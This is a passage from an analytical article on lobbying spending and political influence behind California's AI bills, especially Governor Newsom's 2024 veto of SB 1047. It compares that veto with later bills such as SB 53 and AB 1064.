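| Google's state lobbying, third quarter of 2024: $10.7 million | Action Fund's federal lobbying, 2024: $490,000 | 22 to 1 |
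| Google's state lobbying, third quarter of 2024: $10.7 million | All Action Fund expenses, 2024: $2.39 million | 4.5 to 1 |
| Google's state lobbying, third quarter of 2024: $10.7 million | Grants to the Center for AI Safety: nearly $10 million | About 1 to 1 |
| OpenAI's state lobbying, 2024: nearly $140,000 | All Action Fund expenses, 2024: $2.39 million | 1 to 17 |

The first three rows use a Google spending total that went mostly to the fight over journalism funding. The table also compares state lobbying with figures for supporters that cover federal lobbying, a nonprofit's entire budget, or grants made before the bill.

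Even better-matched totals would not show how much was spent on SB 1047, because California's reports are not broken down by bill. For example, Tech Policy Press found that Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported nearly $200,000 of California lobbying in the first half of 2025, and that both worked on many bills, including two about AI companion chatbots, SB 243 and AB 1064. TechNet also ran roughly $10,000 of digital advertisements against AB 1064. Their cost can be assigned to that bill because the advertisements named it, but the rest of TechNet's lobbying spending can't be divided by bill.

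Some spending, such as the cost of polls, may never appear in a lobbying report. Both sides promoted polls in 2024. In its August poll, the California Chamber of Commerce told respondents that small startups could face tens of millions of dollars in fines, although the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The poll found 28% in favour and 46% against. The same month, the AI Policy Institute, a pollster that favours regulation, asked about safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm and found 70% support. Astral Codex Ten reports that a question worded jointly by the two sides found 62% for and 25% against. A group that paid for a poll but did not otherwise lobby the state might have had nothing to file.

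The known totals set an upper limit on the Action Fund's spending on SB 1047 and on OpenAI's reported state lobbying on the bill, but they give no useful lower limit for either. There are no figures for TechNet, Microsoft or the other two sponsors. Either side could therefore have spent more than the other.

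## Whether lobbying money explains the SB 1047 veto

In a message to the state Senate on 29 September 2024, Newsom (2024) explained the veto mainly as a disagreement about which models to regulate. SB 1047 covered models above a threshold of cost and computing power. Newsom wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to a large model doing the most basic tasks, even if no one had deployed it in a high-risk setting, relied on it for critical decisions or given it sensitive data.

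Newsom did not accept all of the opponents' arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. But he wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. The same day, he named three experts who would help the state develop such rules (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). One of them, the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, had openly opposed SB 1047.

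Wiener replied in a statement from his office that Newsom's veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Both complaints can follow from choosing models by size, since a size threshold can miss a dangerous small model and burden harmless uses of a large one. Newsom's demand that the rules keep pace with the technology is less convincing, because the bill would have let a state agency change its computing thresholds starting in 2027, and he did not mention this. He also cannot have considered it a fatal flaw to regulate only the most advanced models, since in 2025 he signed SB 53, another Wiener bill that covers those models but imposes milder duties.

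Supporters of SB 1047 mostly attributed the veto to the tech industry's influence rather than to Newsom's stated reasons. Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) blamed a "tech industry pressure campaign". Teri Olle, whose group co-sponsored the bill, said in a statement published in the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* that the bill's failure showed the industry's "enduring power and influence". However, companies report only some forms of pressure and influence as lobbying.

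### The competing explanations

Jeremy B. White and Lara Korte, in Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, called the veto one of Governor Newsom's least surprising moves of the year. Some of the opponents' lobbyists, including Andreessen Horowitz's Jason Kinney, had close ties to Newsom. The case that lobbying money explains the veto is that opponents paid people with access to the governor and then got the decision they wanted. The sums disclosed before the decision were modest. Google and Meta together spent nearly $800,000 from January to June on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies, according to the Los Angeles Times.

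Some opponents could reach Newsom without a lobbyist. Ron Conway, a San Francisco investor who fought the bill, was among more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who each gave over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall. Capitol Weekly describes Conway as someone Newsom listens to on technology. But Conway had also supported Wiener, and that did not stop Wiener from writing the bill. According to Transformer, Conway also held a stake in Anthropic, which leaned towards supporting the bill. The recall donations came more than two years before Wiener introduced SB 1047, so they are better evidence of a long relationship than of payment for a veto.

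Newsom's remarks suggest that access mattered. Days before the veto, he said SB 1047 was one of those bills where "it depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. He also described standing backstage at an AI conference while two leaders in the field argued over whether he should sign, so supporters reached him too. There is no public count of how many people on each side did.

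On 15 August eight California Democrats in the House, led by Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on its science committee, also urged Newsom to veto the bill. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called this "an admittedly unusual move". The eight argued that methods for measuring AI risks were "still in their infancy", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). They also thought the bill concentrated on extreme or hypothetical dangers, neglected existing harms such as deepfakes, and made unreasonable demands of open-source developers. Lofgren then wrote to the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, and contacted other state lawmakers before a key vote.

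Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, was probably the most important of these critics because she was close to Newsom. In KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*, she called the bill "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed". Politico reported that many people saw her intervention as an attempt to undercut Wiener, a likely rival to her daughter for Pelosi's House seat. Pelosi denied this, telling KQED that her objection had "nothing to do with elections". Wiener started a campaign for the seat in October 2025, but that is weak evidence about Pelosi's motives a year earlier.

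Newsom's reasons partly resemble Lofgren's. He had asked for "empirical evidence and science", and in a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats praising the veto, she repeated her view that an AI risk framework should rest on "empirical data". But Lofgren also wanted the federal government to handle the issue, while Newsom had defended California's right to act alone. She may have persuaded him of the need for evidence, or he may have already agreed. Transformer noted that Google was a major donor to Lofgren and two of the other signers, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna. Those donations would be federal campaign money, which California's lobbying totals don't include. Some of the House critics also had AI companies' headquarters in their districts.

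The industry also matters to the state budget. California relies heavily on taxes from wealthy residents, and the technology industry's booms and busts had recently helped turn a large surplus into a deficit. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told Politico that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill with so much organised local opposition, especially from the industry behind the biggest swings in income tax revenue. A governor could have this concern without being lobbied. Still, neither Politico nor the Los Angeles Times gives an estimate of how much revenue SB 1047 would have cost the state, and the bill applied only to developers of the largest models. The fear was probably more about whether California would keep attracting AI companies than about those developers' compliance costs. Newsom wrote in his veto message that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50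 leading AI companies.

Newsom's sympathy for the industry long predates the bill. He got to know many of its leaders while he was in San Francisco city government, and his 2008 wedding guest list included Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, is godfather to his oldest child. In 2023 Newsom vetoed a union-backed bill to require human operators in heavy self-driving trucks, and he rejected a similar bill the day before he vetoed SB 1047. Fortune (2024) reported that he warned on stage with Benioff in mid-September that SB 1047 could have a chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers. This record makes the veto unsurprising even without any lobbying in 2024. But his views developed among the same people who later funded his campaigns, so it is hard to separate the effect of his sympathy from that of the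 industry's money.

Newsom's presidential prospects are a more speculative explanation for the veto. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, told Politico that angering technology donors was "a scary thing" for anyone considering a run in the next four to eight years. That is reasonable in general, but it is not evidence of what Newsom was thinking. Most of the polls that the two sides promoted found majority support for the bill, so a future candidate also had a reason to sign it.

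Newsom's office disputed that he had taken the industry's side. His spokesman, Bob Salladay, told Politico that the governor "rejects the friend-or-enemy framing about the tech industry" and pointed to the AI bills Newsom had signed that month.

### Testing the money explanation

Both houses passed SB 1047 by wide margins despite the long list of opponents, so if lobbying money decided the bill's fate, it did so only after the bill reached Newsom. Wiener had already dropped some of the enforcement provisions, which he told KQED was largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom during a budget deficit. The opposition may also have helped to weaken the bill before it passed.

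The bill's passage is weaker evidence about lobbying's influence on Newsom than about its influence on the legislature. Persuading one governor may be easier than persuading a majority in two chambers, and Politico reported that critics increasingly put their hopes in Newsom as the bill advanced. Legislators who expected a veto could also vote for the bill without facing the consequences of it becoming law.

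Google's campaign contributions are also weak evidence that money led to the veto. On 13 September, Google gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor, Eleni Kounalakis, an average of about $2,700 each, according to CalMatters. The Legislature had adjourned two weeks earlier, so none of the 39 had another vote on SB 1047, and the lieutenant governor does not decide which bills to sign. Newsom, who still had to decide, was not among the recipients. Google may have wanted to thank legislators or build goodwill for the next session, and the recipients included Buffy Wicks, who had just negotiated the journalism deal.

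In its review of 2024 lobbying, CalMatters wrote that Google "got its way" on both journalism funding and AI regulation. That is true of SB 1047's final outcome, but CalMatters calculated success rates in the same article by whether the Legislature passed a bill, even if the governor later vetoed it. By that standard, Google's opposition to SB 1047 failed and the bill's sponsors succeeded.

Success rates are a poor guide to the effect of lobbying money, partly because an organisation can raise its rate by backing bills that would have passed anyway. CalMatters found that corporate lobbying succeeded about 60% of the time, which it considered a likely undercount. The state's two biggest-spending unions succeeded nearly 70% of the time, slightly more often than the Western States Petroleum Association, which spent about five times as much as either.

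Other bills offer a better comparison, because the industry opposed some that became law and some that did not.

| Bill | Industry's position | Legislature | Newsom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024), safety of the largest models | Mostly opposed | Passed | Vetoed |
| AB 2930 (2024), discrimination by automated systems | Opposed | Narrowed, then withdrawn by its author | No decision |
| AB 3211 (2024), labels on AI-generated content | Split | Died in the Senate | No decision |
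| SB 976 (2024), addictive feeds for minors | Opposed | Passed | Signed |
| SB 53 (2025), transparency about the most advanced models | Anthropic in favour | Passed | Signed |
| SB 243 (2025), safeguards for AI companions | Split | Passed | Signed |
| AB 1064 (2025), children's access to AI companions | Opposed | Passed | Vetoed |

AB 2930 fits the money explanation better than SB 1047 does. It originally covered discrimination in housing, finance, insurance, health care and employment, with fines of $25,000 per violation. The Senate Appropriations Committee limited it to employment, where state agencies were already drafting rules, and its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, withdrew it. KQED reported that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against the bill, as did nearly 100 companies from other industries, including Pfizer and Blue Shield of California. Josh Lowenthal, who shelved his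 bill on social media harms after the same committee weakened it, told Pluribus News that opponents had deliberately targeted the committee stage. But the breadth of the opposition to AB 2930 could explain the result as well as the money could.

Large companies' support did not guarantee success either. Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI backed AB 3211, Wicks's bill on labelling AI-generated content, but the Senate never took it up. Other technology companies opposed the bill, according to KQED's *Newsom Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures*, so the industry lobbied on both sides.

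Newsom also signed many AI bills that September. His office counted 17, but its list has 18 entries. Two of them, AB 1831 and SB 1381, have the same description, an extension of child-pornography laws to AI-generated material, so it probably counted them as one. *California Governor Signs 18 AI Bills Into Law*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, also lists 18, but it omits SB 1381 and includes AB 2905, on artificial voices in telemarketing calls. Together, the two lists contain 19 different bills.

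Most of these laws deal with specific uses of AI, such as deepfakes or insurance decisions, which is the approach Newsom preferred in his veto message. They show that he was willing to regulate AI, but many placed few requirements on AI developers, so they do not show that he was willing to defy the industry. SB 976, which limits addictive social media feeds for minors, is a better test because Newsom signed it over the objections of NetChoice, a trade association, and Chamber of Progress, whose members include Meta and Google. Industry opposition was therefore not enough to secure a veto, though it could still have been decisive on SB 1047, the AI bill that the industry fought hardest.

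### The 2025 bills

Meta reported spending at least $4.6 million on state lobbying in 2025, according to CalMatters, about seven times what it reported for the first nine months of 2024. Google's total fell from more than $10 million in 2024 to just over $3.5 million in 2025. Meta also gave $1.245 million to nonprofits in 2025 at the request of California officials, including Newsom. A spokesman for Newsom told CalMatters that such donations do not influence the governor.

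Newsom signed SB 53 that autumn, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties from developers that do not comply, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025). Politico (2025) called it a "compromise win" for Wiener. The signing shows that heavy lobbying by large technology companies does not always prevent new rules for AI developers. The campaign against SB 1047 may still have influenced the law by leading Wiener to write a milder bill.

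Two weeks later Newsom vetoed AB 1064, Bauer-Kahan's bill to keep children away from companion chatbots that might foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations. He said such broad restrictions might unintentionally lead to a total ban for minors, Newsday reported. The Senate had already narrowed the bill to meet some of its opponents' concerns. The same day, Newsom signed SB 243, a weaker companion-chatbot bill that some industry groups had come to support.

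Common Sense Media, which sponsored AB 1064, blamed the bill's failure on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, found that four industry groups active on both chatbot bills reported a total of just under $500,000 in state lobbying in the first half of 2025, while Common Sense and Tech Oversight California, another early supporter of both bills, reported a total of about $95,500. The industry groups outspent these two by about five to one, but both totals cover other bills and leave out the third quarter, when lobbying was probably at its peak.

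In both 2024 and 2025, Newsom vetoed the broader bill and signed narrower ones. He might have done this because he sincerely preferred targeted rules or because the industry had persuaded him, since companies usually prefer narrower rules too. Annual spending totals can't show which explanation is right, because Meta's $4.6 million covers the year in which he both signed SB 53 and vetoed AB 1064.
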